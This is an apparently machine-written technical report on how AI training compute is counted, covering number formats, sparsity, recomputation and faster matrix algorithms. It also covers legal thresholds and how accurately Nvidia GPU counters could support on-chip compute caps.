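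*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* documents two runs that differ mainly in format. Nvidia trained the same 12-billion-parameter language model twice on 10 trillion tokens (word fragments), once mostly in FP8 and once mostly in FP4. In the FP8 run, the linear layers in three of the model's 62 blocks used BF16 instead, and in the FP4 run those in ten blocks did. Each weight takes part in three MACs per token, or six FLOP, so either run took roughly 6 × 12 billion × 10 trillion = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. If every block did an equal share of that work, the totals would be:

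| | FP8 run | FP4 run |
|---|---|---|
| Share of linear layers in the small format | about 95% | 84% |
| Share in BF16 | about 5% | 16% |
| Average bits per operation | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Operations | 7.2 × 10^23 | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Bit-weighted total | 6.0 × 10^24 | 4.3 × 10^24 |
| Score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning | 62.62% | 62.58% |

The shares of arithmetic differ somewhat from the shares of layers, because layers vary in size and the attention calculations and output layer also stayed in higher precision. Even so, shrinking the small format from eight bits to four cut the bit-weighted total by only about 30%. At GB200 peak rates, the 16% of operations remaining in BF16 would take over 40% of the time spent on these layers.

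The two models performed nearly equally. The FP4 model's prediction error stayed within 1% of the FP8 model's for most of the run and ended a little over 1.5% higher, and it did slightly worse on coding tests. This favors plain counting for any threshold meant as a proxy for what a model can do, since the two models had equal plain totals and nearly equal performance. A bit-weighted threshold would have let the FP4 developer train about 40% longer for the same weighted total.

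The evidence is limited to one fairly small model and comes from a company that sells FP4 hardware. The same paper also contains a counterexample: when Nvidia trained an 8-billion-parameter model in both 4-bit formats, the MXFP4 version needed 36% more tokens to match the NVFP4 version. Because both formats have four bits, neither way of counting would show that an NVFP4 operation was worth more than an MXFP4 operation.

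More recent runs also change format partway through. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a language model that its developers trained in NVFP4 for about 4.5 trillion tokens before continuing in BF16 toward 6 trillion. Unlike Nvidia, they also used FP4 in the first and last layers. Training was only about 20% faster in FP4 than in BF16, rather than the nominal four times faster, because the matrix multiplications that FP4 speeds up take only part of the training time.

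Pedersen and colleagues followed a larger run, on 6,144 GB200s, that mixed BF16, FP8 and NVFP4. While looking for faults, its developers sometimes switched everything to BF16, and each chip's FLOP/s stayed roughly the same. A plain count would have kept rising at the same pace through those periods, but a bit-weighted count would have risen faster, even though the developers were getting no more training done.

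### Emulated precision

A chip can also use several operations in a small format to do the work of one in a large format. Scientific programs often need the accuracy of FP32 but want the speed of tensor cores. They can get both by splitting each FP32 matrix into two FP16 matrices, one with the leading digits and one with the remainder. If A = A₁ + A₂ and B = B₁ + B₂, then:

A × B = A₁B₁ + A₁B₂ + A₂B₁ + A₂B₂

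Earlier methods computed all four products. Ootomo and Yokota (2022), in *Recovering single precision accuracy from Tensor Cores*, found that they could drop the product of the two remainders without losing accuracy. They also did part of the addition outside the tensor cores, because rounding inside them had caused much of the error in earlier attempts, and scaled up the remainders so that small ones were not lost.

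On an A100, one method delivered 51 trillion FLOP/s at FP32 accuracy, compared with a peak of 19.5 trillion on the general-purpose cores, but it handled only part of FP32's range of values. A version using TF32 covered nearly all of that range and reached 33 trillion FLOP/s.

To deliver 51 trillion FLOP/s, the tensor cores had to perform about 153 trillion. For the 8,192 example, an on-chip counter would record 3.3 × 10^12 FLOP, although the multiplication the user asked for takes 1.1 × 10^12. The bit-weighted total would be 5.3 × 10^13, or 1.5 times the figure for ordinary FP32. Weighting by bits therefore reduces the overcount from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5. The emulated version would still run faster than ordinary FP32.

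Users do not always choose the format that the chip runs. Pedersen and colleagues found that Nvidia's matrix library sometimes performs TF32 multiplications largely on the FP16 circuits. Two owners running the same program with different versions of the library could therefore get different bit-weighted totals.

This kind of error is fairly harmless for a cap, because emulation makes the count too high and an owner cannot use it to hide work. The overcounting would mainly burden laboratories that run simulations on capped chips, since AI training seldom needs FP32 accuracy in its matrix multiplications.

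### Integers and models without multiplication

Neural networks can also run on integers. *Dissecting Tensor Cores via Microbenchmarks* (Sun, Li et al., 2022) lists 8-bit, 4-bit and 1-bit integers among the types that the A100's tensor cores accept, though Nvidia's early description of the H100 mentioned only the 8-bit kind. A meter that counts only floating-point operations would record nothing if the 8,192 example ran in 8-bit integers.

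Some models go further and avoid multiplication in most of their layers. In BitNet b1.58, which Microsoft researchers published in 2024, every weight in the main layers is −1, 0 or 1, so a chip can subtract, skip or add each input instead of multiplying it. The 8,192 example would then take no multiplications and at most 5.5 × 10^11 additions, which is half the usual number of operations. A MAC-based measure does not fit this kind of computation, so the manufacturer of a chip built only to add could argue that the chip's MAC rate, and therefore its TPP, was zero.

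This loophole is small on today's GPUs. Nvidia's tensor cores have no format for weights of −1, 0 and 1, so a program has to store them in a supported format, and the chip then performs and counts ordinary multiplications. An owner could instead do the additions on the general-purpose cores, where a tensor-core meter would miss them. But the example would then take 16 milliseconds on an H100, about 30 times as long as on the tensor cores in FP8, assuming that each of the 128 FP32 units in every multiprocessor does one addition per cycle. Training is harder to move to those cores than everyday use, because the developer needs a more precise copy of the weights to accumulate small adjustments. The loophole would grow if someone built an accelerator for such models, and the counting rule would then have to cover additions done without multiplications.

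### What the law counts

The EU sets its compute thresholds in floating-point operations (FLOP). A model that can generate text, audio, images or video generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, and the presumption of systemic risk begins above 10^25. The AI Act defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers. An FP4 multiplication therefore counts as much as an FP32 one, and on a literal reading an integer multiplication does not count.

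Executive Order 14110 closed the second gap by setting its threshold at 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", also without weighting them by bits. The AI Diffusion Rule uses plain counts for models and TPP for chips, which makes some sense. A threshold for models is a proxy for their ability, which depends little on the number format if Nvidia's two runs are typical, whereas a rule for chips concerns how much work the hardware can do.

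A regulator who switched from counting FLOP to bit-weighted counting but kept the threshold at 10^25 would in effect lower it by a factor of 16 for BF16 and of four for FP4. Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter training run, at 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, falls far below 10^25, but the same run done entirely in BF16 would have a bit-weighted total of 1.2 × 10^25.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), whether computation counts toward the total depends on its purpose, not its number format. Developers should generally include all computation that contributes to the model's abilities, but not tests that only measure the model. If they generate 100 training examples with a model of their own and keep the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts, unless the data are publicly accessible. Developers often run finished models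 on integers to save time, so a literal reading of "floating-point operations" could leave out much of the computation used to generate examples.

Developers may estimate the total from their GPU use or from the model's design. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that either estimate must be accurate to within 30%. A developer who reported 10^25 FLOP could therefore have used between 0.7 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

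A mistake about formats can easily exceed that margin. A developer who estimates from GPU use multiplies the chips' running time by their peak rate and their utilization. If the run was in FP8 but the developer uses the FP16 peak, the result is half the true figure. Mixed runs require a peak that reflects the mixture, and Pedersen and colleagues calculate it by dividing the total operations by the time that each format's share would take at its own peak. For an H100 doing half its operations in FP16 and half in FP8, this gives:

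1 ÷ (0.5/989 + 0.5/1,978) ≈ 1,319 trillion FLOP/s

A simple average of the two peaks would be 1,484 trillion, about 12% too high. That alone would use up over a third of the permitted error, and any mistake about utilization could add to it.

### What a chip could apply by itself

A tensor core executes fixed instructions, each of which specifies the size and format of the blocks to multiply. One instruction on the A100 multiplies a 16 × 16 block by a 16 × 8 block. Sun and colleagues' method counts this as 16 × 8 × 16 = 2,048 MACs, so the 8,192 example takes about 268 million such instructions. A meter could add 4,096 FLOP for each instruction without any information about the program.

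Weighting operations by bits would be almost as easy as counting them, because the format is part of the instruction. For a 16-bit multiplication that counts as 4,096 operations, the meter would add 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 instead of 4,096. A chip can execute only the formats its circuits support, so the manufacturer could build in a complete list of weights at the factory. Agreeing on the weights would be difficult. TF32 could count as 19 or 32 bits and NVFP4 as 4 or 4.5, and the rule would have to settle whether scaling counts as extra work. The same list could give integers whatever weight the rule required.

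An on-chip counter could count only the operations the chip performed, not the ones the user wanted, because three FP16 products that together emulate one FP32 product use the same instructions as three unrelated FP16 products. Nor could it measure the EU's total, which depends on why a developer ran a calculation and includes work on other chips.

A chip could keep a separate total for each number format, so the weights would not have to be fixed in advance. This would take about a dozen counters instead of one, but a regulator could apply any weighting and revise it later. A chip that halts at a cap without outside contact would still have to compare a single number with its limit, so each license would have to include the weights along with the allowance.

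## How sparsity, recomputation and faster algorithms change the count

A rule that gives every number format a weight still has to say which operations to weight. Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices has at least three possible totals:

- The mathematical total is the number of operations the task calls for. It follows from the dimensions of the matrices, and here it is 1.1 × 10^12 FLOP.
- The issued total is the number of operations in the instructions that the program sends to the chip. Repeated work raises it and shortcuts lower it.
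- The performed total is the number of operations the circuits carry out. It is lower than the issued total if the circuits skip some of them.

For an ordinary matrix multiplication, the three counts nearly agree. The small difference arises because programs pad incomplete blocks with zeros, which adds a few percent for large matrices.

A hardware counter cannot record the mathematical total, as the example of emulated FP32 shows. A counter that adds a fixed number for each instruction records the issued total, or the performed total if the manufacturer sets the right number for instructions that skip work. Recent versions of Nsight Compute, Nvidia's profiling tool, count the chip's operations and not the model's, according to a reply in *Why the Compute Throughput's value is different from the actual Performance*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum. The fixed number can be wrong. For example,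 an older version multiplied the A100's tensor instructions by 512, a factor from an earlier chip whose instructions each did fewer operations. Nvidia's support staff said in the thread that this was probably a bug.

Manufacturers also choose their own counting conventions. For the general-purpose units in AMD's GPUs, *Pipeline metrics* counts a floating-point addition or multiplication as one operation and a fused multiply-add as two. It counts any integer instruction as one, so an integer MAC counts for half as much as a floating-point MAC. Each instruction on these units works on dozens of numbers at once, but a program can make it skip some of them. AMD notes that its instruction counts stay the same however many are skipped.

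### Two zeros in every four

Many weights in a trained network matter so little that developers can set them to zero, which is called pruning. Since the A100, Nvidia's tensor cores have been able to skip such weights if they follow a pattern called 2:4 sparsity, in which at least two of every four consecutive weights are zero. Nvidia described the method in *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (2021). It works as follows:

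1. The developer sets two weights in each group of four to zero, often the two smallest, and usually retrains the model to recover its accuracy.
2. The software stores the two remaining weights, with a 2-bit index for each that gives its place in the group.
3. The tensor core uses the indices to pick out the two matching inputs, and multiplies only those.

Suppose the four weights are 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.4, and the inputs are 2, 5, 3 and 1. An ordinary tensor-core instruction does four MACs and gets 1.8 + 0 + 0 − 0.4 = 1.4. A sparse instruction does two, 0.9 × 2 and −0.4 × 1, and gets the same answer.

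If one of the 8,192 × 8,192 matrices has this pattern, the standard formula still gives 1.1 × 10^12 FLOP, but the circuits perform only 5.5 × 10^11. Nvidia's datasheets use the larger count, so they list the H100 at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in FP16 "with sparsity", twice its dense rate. *Dense vs Sparse Tensor Core Performance (FP16)*, another forum thread, discusses the same doubling on a gaming card, whose sparse peak of 1,024 MACs per cycle in each multiprocessor includes 512 multiplications by zero that the hardware skips. Export rules avoid the problem by using the dense rate.

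The sparsity pattern varies with the number format. *RT-Lynx* (2026) lists one zero in every two numbers for TF32 and four in every eight for FP4 and 4-bit integers. Each pattern removes half the multiplications, so the same correction factor would work for every format.

It is less clear whether Nvidia's own counters include the multiplications that a sparse instruction skips. *Tensor Core Flops* lists separate Nsight Compute totals for tensor-core operations with sparsity on and off, but the descriptions in its list are cut short and don't make this clear. An engineer could find out by running a sparse multiplication of known size and reading the counter. Because the totals are separate, a regulator could then halve or double the sparse total as the rule required.

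The counter that data centers routinely monitor measures tensor activity, which NVIDIA's *Profiling* defines as the fraction of cycles in which the tensor cores' pipeline is active. The definition does not mention sparse instructions. According to *Compression Trinity* (2026), a survey of ways to shrink language models, a sparse tensor core covers twice as much of the matrix as a dense one in the same number of cycles. On that basis, an inspector who converts cycles into operations at the dense peak rate would get 5.5 × 10^11 FLOP for the sparse 8,192 example, while using the sparse peak rate would give 1.1 × 10^12.

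In practice, sparsity reduces running time by less than it reduces arithmetic. In *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, Qin (2026) measured median speedups for FP8 multiplications of 1.65 times on one Nvidia chip, 1.42 times on an H100 and 1.33 times on a Blackwell card. If the owner of an H100 switched a job from dense to sparse FP8, the count of operations performed would fall to 50% of its dense value, and the count of elapsed cycles would fall to about 70% at the same clock frequency. A count that included the skipped multiplications would not change.

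Few developers currently use this possible loophole, because removing half the weights makes a model much less accurate. *SlideSparse* (Shao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that it cut the accuracy of Qwen3, a family of open language models, from 54% to 15% on reasoning tests. Retraining can restore the lost accuracy. Qin tested a retrained model that matched the dense version on school mathematics problems and processed prompts 27% faster, but Qin's own, shorter retraining runs fell well short of that. Where a chip offered a smaller number format, switching to it was faster and more accurate than adding sparsity. In 2026, vLLM and LLM Compressor, two widely used open-source tools for running compressed models, dropped support for 2:4 sparsity because few people relied on it.

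Sparsity is harder still to use in training. The groups of four must lie along the direction in which the tensor core adds up the products. The backward pass, which computes the gradients, uses the weight matrix with its rows and columns swapped, so the groups no longer line up. *Search Spaces for Neural Model Training* (2021) solves this by choosing a pattern for each 4 × 4 block that works in both directions. Of the 90 patterns with exactly two weights left in every row and column, it picks the one that keeps the largest weights. But only two of the three matrix multiplications needed to train a layer involve the weights. If the other one remains dense, sparsity removes at most a third of the operations.

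### Scattered zeros

Zeros don't reduce the number of operations a tensor core performs or the time it takes unless they follow a pattern like 2:4. *NVIDIA Tensor Core Programmability, Performance & Precision* (Markidis, Chien and colleagues, 2018) explains that the first generation performed only one kind of operation, a multiply-accumulate on 4 × 4 matrices. Later tensor cores work on larger blocks but are just as rigid. If 90% of the weights in the 8,192 example were zero and scattered at random, the chip would still perform 1.1 × 10^12 FLOP in the same time, although only 1.1 × 10^11 of them could affect the answer.

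The hardware doesn't speed up even regular patterns if they have too few zeros. Shao and colleagues wanted to use a milder pattern that removes only two weights in every eight, which preserves accuracy much better. Their program splits each group of eight into three overlapping groups of four and assigns each remaining weight to one of them, so that no group has more than two weights. On suitable workloads it ran 1.33 times as fast as the dense version.

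This trick can raise a counter's total even though the job finishes sooner, because it replaces eight positions with three groups of four, or 12 positions. In the 8,192 example, a counter that included the skipped multiplications would record 1.65 × 10^12 FLOP, 50% more than the dense version, although the circuits would perform only 8.2 × 10^11. Counting performed operations is therefore better for sparse instructions, because that count cannot rise when the chip does less work.

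### Experts and masks

Mixture-of-experts models avoid arithmetic without special hardware. They divide part of each layer into many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token to a few of them. The chip receives no instructions for the unused experts, so they add nothing to a hardware count.

Mistakes arise when someone estimates the total from the size of the model. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token:

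With active parameters: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

With all parameters: 6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP

The correct figure is the first, a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The second is six times the threshold.

Professionals also get these formulas wrong. Pedersen and colleagues investigated a mixture-of-experts training job on 288 GPUs with a reported utilization of 54%, which would have made it one of the most efficient in Nvidia's fleet. The hardware counters gave 26%. The training software calculated operations as if the experts processed 2,048 numbers per token, but the model first compressed them to 512, so the software overstated the operations about threefold. The corrected formula gave 18%. In another case, the model mixed different types of layers, but the software counted them all as the same compute-intensive type. After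 engineers fixed this, the software's utilization figures for similar jobs were within one percentage point of the counters' figures.

Operation counts for attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to the others, can differ by about a factor of two depending on the counting convention. For a text of 8,192 tokens, the model computes an 8,192 × 8,192 grid with a score for each pair. It uses only about half of the grid because a causal mask prevents tokens from drawing on later ones. The formula in Google's 2022 PaLM paper counts the whole grid, while the benchmarks for FlashAttention-2, a widely used attention program, count half.

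Counting only half of the attention grid lowers the total more for longer texts. In the forward pass, a standard transformer layer of width h uses about 24h² FLOP per token to multiply by the weights, plus another 4sh for attention over a text of s tokens if the whole grid is counted. With h = 8,192, counting half the grid lowers the total by 7% for a text of 8,192 tokens and by 36% for one of 131,072.

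A hardware counter would count every operation the program performs, even if the result is discarded. A simple program computes the whole grid and then discards the masked half. FlashAttention-2 skips blocks that lie entirely in the masked half but computes those on the diagonal in full. With blocks of 128 × 128, it computes 2,080 of the 4,096 blocks, or 51% of the grid.

### Repeating work to save memory

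The backward pass of training uses the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations. Storing all of them can take more memory than the chip has, so developers often keep a few and recalculate the rest when the backward pass reaches them. This is called activation recomputation or activation checkpointing.

If the forward pass takes F operations, the backward pass takes about 2F, so a training step normally takes about 3F. Full recomputation repeats the forward pass, which raises the total to about 4F, or a third more. Engineers call the 3F count "model FLOP" and the 4F count "hardware FLOP". Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter run took about 7.2 × 10^23 model FLOP, and full recomputation would have raised its hardware count to about 9.6 × 10^23.

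Google reported that PaLM reached 46.2% utilization in model FLOP and 57.8% in hardware FLOP, which is about a quarter higher. Pedersen and colleagues found a similar gap in a run that trained an 8-billion-parameter image and video model on 256 GB200s. Utilization was 26% by the model's formula and 34% by the counters. The formula left out the repeated forward pass, and adding it raised the formula's figure to 33%.

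Attention programs also recompute some results. FlashAttention-2 does not store the matrix of attention scores, so it recalculates the scores in the backward pass. This raises the number of matrix multiplications per training step from six to seven, an increase of one sixth for the attention part alone.

A chip's counter includes repeated work, which is awkward for a cap based on a legal threshold. Full recomputation alone makes the hardware count 33% higher than the model count, which exceeds the 30% error that the EU allows in a developer's estimate. Counting repeated work would also make a cap stricter for owners whose chips have little memory. They would use up their allowance a third faster than owners with enough memory to avoid recomputation, without getting a better model.

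### Multiplying matrices with fewer operations

The formula 2MNK assumes the usual method of multiplying matrices. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a cheaper one. Divide each matrix into quarters, so that A₁₂ is the top right quarter of A. The ordinary method then needs eight multiplications of quarters, two for each quarter of the result. The top right quarter of the result, for example, is A₁₁B₁₂ + A₁₂B₂₂, which Strassen rewrites as:

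A₁₁(B₁₂ − B₂₂) + (A₁₁ + A₁₂)B₂₂

This also takes two multiplications, but other quarters of the result can reuse them. In all, Strassen needs seven multiplications and 18 additions.

For the 8,192 example, seven multiplications of 4,096 × 4,096 quarters take 9.6 × 10^11 FLOP, a saving of 12.5%. The additions take only about 3 × 10^8 operations, but they move a lot of data. An H100 running at its FP16 peak would save 0.14 milliseconds on the multiplications. If every addition read its inputs from main memory and wrote its result back, the additions would take about 0.54 milliseconds at the H100's memory speed of 3.35 terabytes per second. A careful programmer can merge some of the additions with the multiplications, and as matrices get larger, the saving grows faster than the time spent on additions. The method also loses some accuracy, because the sums may need more significant bits than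 the original numbers, and FP8 and FP4 have few.

Applying Strassen's method again to each quarter saves more. Two rounds reduce the multiplications needed for 4 × 4 matrices from 64 to 49. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and improve programs, had found a way to use 48 for matrices of complex numbers. Other researchers soon found versions for real numbers. The improvement over Strassen is about 2%, so it matters more to mathematics than to compute caps. AlphaEvolve also shortened the training of Google's Gemini models by 1% by finding a better way to divide matrices into blocks, but this doesn't change the number of mathematical operations.

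Table-lookup methods avoid nearly all the multiplications. MADDNESS, which Davis Blalock and John Guttag published in 2021, cuts each row of inputs into short pieces and replaces each piece with the most similar of 16 stored patterns. The program calculates each pattern's contribution to each output in advance, then looks up those contributions and adds them. With pieces of 16 numbers, the 8,192 example would take 512 additions for each entry in the result, or 3.4 × 10^10 in all, which is about 3% of the usual total. A tensor-core counter would record none of these additions.

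The answers are only approximate, however, and Blalock and Guttag tested the method on ordinary processors with small image classifiers. Training would be harder because the weights change at every step, which makes the tables out of date, and because choosing the nearest example is an all-or-nothing decision that provides no useful gradient. No developer is known to have trained a large model with either table lookups or a Strassen-type method.

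### The size of each effect in practice

| Source of the difference | Effect on the count | Use in large-scale training |
|---|---|---|
| 2:4 sparsity | Up to one third fewer operations performed | Rare |
| Counting idle experts by mistake | 18 times too high for DeepSeek-V3 | Affects formulas, not hardware counts |
| Counting half the attention grid | 7% lower at 8,192 tokens, 36% at 131,072 | Both conventions are common |
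| Full recomputation | 33% higher | Common, though often only partial |
| One round of Strassen's method | 12.5% lower | None known |
| Table lookup | Almost nothing left to count | None known |

Recomputation is the effect most likely to matter today for an on-chip counter. It raises the hardware count above the model count, so a cap converted directly from a legal threshold would stop some runs too early but would not let any run exceed the threshold. Sparsity and Strassen's method have the opposite effect. They are rare because they seldom save enough time to justify the effort, but a cap would give owners a different reason to use them. An owner close to the limit might accept a slower program if it used 12.5% less of the allowance.

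## How accurately existing chips count their own work

Nvidia's data-center GPUs already keep a continuous record of how busy their tensor cores are. In May 2026, Pedersen and colleagues published what they believe is the first systematic test of how well that record tracks the arithmetic in AI training. They wanted to find wasted capacity, but training software reported an efficiency figure for only about 20% of the work on the clusters they reviewed, and some of those figures were wrong. They wanted a measurement that works for any program without changing its code, which a compute cap also needs.

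### The metric

Their metric, overall FLOP utilization (OFU), combines two readings from the chip. One is the share of tensor-active cycles, the clock cycles in which the tensor cores are executing instructions. The other is the clock frequency:

OFU = share of tensor-active cycles × (clock frequency ÷ maximum clock frequency)

The second factor is needed because a chip's peak rate assumes the maximum clock frequency. Suppose an H100's tensor cores are active in half of all cycles and the clock averages 1.35 gigahertz, compared with a maximum of 1.83. The OFU is then 0.5 × 0.74, or 37%. If all the work is in FP16, the chip is performing 37% of 989 trillion FLOP/s, or about 365 trillion.

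An example in Nvidia's documentation shows the problem with estimating throughput from tensor core activity without a clock reading. A test program on an A100 reached about 253 trillion FLOP/s while the tensor cores were active 93% of the time, but 93% of the A100's peak is 290 trillion FLOP/s. A clock averaging 1.23 GHz instead of the maximum 1.41 GHz would explain the gap. That is plausible under a heavy load, but the example doesn't list the frequency.

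### Five sources of error

The largest error for ordinary matrix multiplication comes from padding. A program divides the result into rectangular tiles and computes them separately. If the matrix doesn't divide evenly, the program pads the last tiles with zeros, and the tensor cores multiply the zeros like any other numbers. One of the programs that Pedersen and colleagues describe uses tiles of 256 × 160. An 8,192 × 8,192 result is exactly 32 tiles long in one direction but 51.2 in the other, so the chip computes 52, which makes 8,320 columns and 1.6% more work. Recent programs also group the tiles into clusters, and rounding up to a whole number of clusters can add more padding.

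The team measured this overhead for square matrices with up to 16,384 rows:

| Matrix size | Average extra FLOP | Most extra FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 or more, in multiples of 128 | 2–3% | about 9% |
| 4,096 or more, any size | about 5% | about 12% |
| Under 512 | Varies widely | over 50% |

Padding affects small matrices most because it is a larger share of the total. With 128 × 128 tiles, for example, a 300 × 300 result is padded to 384 × 384, which has 64% more elements. Training a large model rarely involves matrices this small.

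For Nvidia's main family of matrix programs, the team could also calculate the padded total in advance. Their predictions matched the count from Nvidia's profiling tool to within 1,000 FLOP in every test, which would be less than one part in a billion in the 8,192 example. This match is good evidence that a GPU can count its tensor operations almost exactly under test conditions. The chip does perform the extra multiplications, so counting them is an error only if a rule uses the mathematical total.

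Number formats introduce a second error. Based on the activity readings for large matrices on a GB200, BF16, FP8 and NVFP4 should have run 1.85, 3.51 and 6.75 times as fast as TF32, but the measured figures were 1.78, 3.27 and 6.10. Pedersen and colleagues regard this as close agreement. It is close enough for finding idle chips, but an operation count based on these readings would overstate NVFP4 work by about 11% relative to TF32.

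Another error arises because the chip averages tensor activity over the whole interval between readings but reports the clock frequency only at the instant of each reading. The frequency can change several times a second. The effect was small in a 50-minute test with a reading every 30 seconds, where the 95% margin of error in OFU was at most 0.22 percentage points, on a value of about 55%.

Using the wrong maximum frequency causes a larger error. An H100 can generally run at up to 1.98 gigahertz, but only up to 1.83 when its tensor cores work in the usual AI formats, so dividing by 1.98 makes every reading 8% too low. Nvidia has not published a separate tensor-core frequency for the GB200. The team used the chip's general maximum because it reproduces the advertised peak.

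A cap could avoid both clock problems by adding up the active cycles themselves. A slower clock produces fewer cycles per second, but each active cycle still represents the same maximum amount of arithmetic. For an H100 working in FP16:

FLOP ≈ average tensor-active cycles per multiprocessor × 132 × 4,096

The last source of error is that OFU does not count arithmetic outside the tensor cores. Pedersen and colleagues call this error negligible because matrix multiplication makes up 99.8% of the operations in a standard transformer layer. Their comparisons with training software could not have revealed a larger error, since the software's formulas also count only matrix multiplication.

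### Tests on known multiplications

To measure the combined error, the team ran 500 matrix multiplications of random dimensions for each of seven combinations of chip and format. Each ran for five minutes. They calculated each job's true utilization from the number of operations it required and how fast it finished, then compared the result with OFU. They then corrected for padding, using an exact count from the profiling tool, and repeated the comparison.

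| Chip and format | Average error of OFU | After correcting for padding | Share within 2 points after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, FP16 | 1.90 points | 0.06 points | 100% |
| H100, TF32 | 3.46 points | 0.50 points | 99% |
| H100, FP8 | 1.58 points | 0.07 points | 100% |
| GB200, FP16 | 1.08 points | 1.04 points | 100% |
| GB200, TF32 | 2.10 points | 1.03 points | 100% |
| GB200, FP8 | 0.64 points | 0.70 points | 100% |
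| GB200, NVFP4 | 1.21 points | 1.15 points | 95% |

On the H100, padding explains nearly all of the error in FP16 and FP8. On the GB200, correcting for padding barely helps except in TF32, because the corrected readings are consistently about one point too low. The team suspects that reading the counters 10,000 times a second caused the low readings, but did not confirm it.

These errors are given in percentage points of the chip's peak, so they would be larger as percentages of a running total of its work. A two-point error is 4% of the work done by a chip at 50% utilization, and 10% at 20% utilization.

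### Tests on real training jobs

The team next compared OFU with the utilization reported by training software in 608 jobs. An internal research group had run the jobs on H100s over two weeks in 2025, using between 8 and 5,888 GPUs per job. Across all jobs, OFU averaged 25.0% and the software's figure averaged 25.1%. For individual jobs, the two figures differed by 6.2 percentage points on average, and by more than ten points in about a fifth of the jobs.

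The correlation between the two figures was 0.53, where 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly. Much of the disagreement came from software errors in 82 jobs that trained models with unusual designs. In the worst example, the mixture-of-experts job, the software overstated the operations about threefold and so reported 54.27% utilization when the counters showed 25.58%. Without the 82 jobs, the correlation rose to 0.78.

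Pedersen and colleagues conclude that large disagreements consistently came from the software's formulas, not the counters. Their data support this for the cases they investigated, but not for all 608 jobs. Even without the 82 miscounted jobs, one in six of the remaining jobs differed by more than ten points. In the mixture-of-experts job, the counters still showed 39% more work than the corrected formula. Recomputation or other work missing from the formula could account for the difference, but the paper doesn't establish the cause.

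The results also varied with the size of the job. The last column below gives the average difference as a share of the software's figure, which matters more for a running total:

| GPUs per job | Jobs | Utilization according to software | Average difference | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 48 | 23.8% | 12.2 points | 51% |
| 64 | 52 | 23.6% | 2.2 points | 9% |
| 288 | 65 | 40.1% | 18.0 points | 45% |
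| 512 | 144 | 23.9% | 3.6 points | 15% |
| 1,024 | 49 | 35.0% | 4.1 points | 12% |
| 5,888 | 9 | 13.6% | 1.5 points | 11% |

The 288-GPU group includes the mixture-of-experts jobs. Nobody has explained the differences in the 16-GPU group, which were large and similar from job to job. That consistency suggests a systematic cause. For jobs on 768 or more GPUs, the relative difference was between 2% and 12%, well within the 30% error that the EU allows developers.

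The strongest results come from the run on 6,144 GB200s that mixed BF16, FP8 and NVFP4. Over 711 hours of training, the moment-to-moment correlation between OFU and the software's utilization figure was 0.718. Averaging over each of the run's 174 jobs largely canceled out short-term fluctuations and raised the correlation to 0.977. The two measures agreed to within one percentage point on average, both with mixed formats and after the developers switched everything to BF16.

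A high correlation is less reassuring for a cap than for Nvidia's purpose. A counter that recorded exactly half of every job's work would correlate perfectly with the true figures, but a chip relying on it would do twice its permitted work. The agreement to within one percentage point is better evidence that the total is accurate, though at 25% utilization one point would be 4% of the work.

### From active cycles to operations

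A tensor-active cycle is not a fixed number of FLOP. In each active cycle, one H100 multiprocessor can perform 4,096 FLOP in FP16, 8,192 in FP8 or 2,048 in TF32. Suppose an H100 runs for five years with its tensor cores active 40% of the time at 1.83 gigahertz. Each multiprocessor would record about 1.15 × 10^17 active cycles. That could represent any of these totals:

| Format used throughout | FLOP over five years |
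|---|---|
| TF32 | 3.1 × 10^22 |
| FP16 or BF16 | 6.2 × 10^22 |
| FP8 | 1.2 × 10^23 |

Converting cycles into FLOP requires knowing how many cycles the chip spent on each number format. The developers supplied that information for the 6,144-GPU run. A regulator without it could assume FP8 throughout, but an owner working in FP16 would then reach the cap after only half the permitted FLOP.

The same counter is much better suited to a bit-weighted cap. On an H100, an active cycle has the same bit-weighted value in FP16 as in FP8, so the cap could use this existing counter without a record of the number format. That would not work on the GB300, where FP4 is fast enough that a cycle's bit-weighted value depends on the format.

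Manufacturers would also have to define an active cycle more carefully. Nvidia describes 100% activity as a tensor instruction every other cycle. A reading of 20% gives the same total whether all the multiprocessors were busy a fifth of the time or a fifth of them were busy all the time. A harder problem is that Nvidia's profiling tool lists separate "tensor" and "tensor core" activity counters, which cover different instructions, so a cap based on the wrong one could miss much of the work. A programmer on Nvidia's developer forum found the descriptions of the two counters confusing.

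Related counters sometimes give readings that look impossible. A user in another forum thread, *DCGM_FI_PROF_SM_ACTIVE is showing a value higher than 100% for MIG devices*, had divided a GPU into two partitions, as cloud companies do to serve several customers. One partition's multiprocessors appeared to be active 129% of the time. In *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) found that multiprocessor utilization could exceed the utilization of the whole GPU, which they had expected never to happen. Both cases involve counters other than the tensor counter, but they show why a meter would need testing in every configuration that owners use.

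### Why exact counts are not continuous

Nvidia's profiling tool, Nsight Compute, can count tensor operations separately for each format. NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide* explains how it collects detailed measurements. The tool places itself between the program and the GPU's driver and usually measures one of the program's kernels at a time. A GPU can run only a limited number of hardware counters at once. If an engineer requests more, the tool repeats the kernel:

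1. It saves all the GPU memory that the kernel can access.
2. It runs the kernel and collects the first group of counts.
3. It restores any memory that the kernel changed.
4. It runs the kernel again for the next group, and repeats the last two steps until it has everything.

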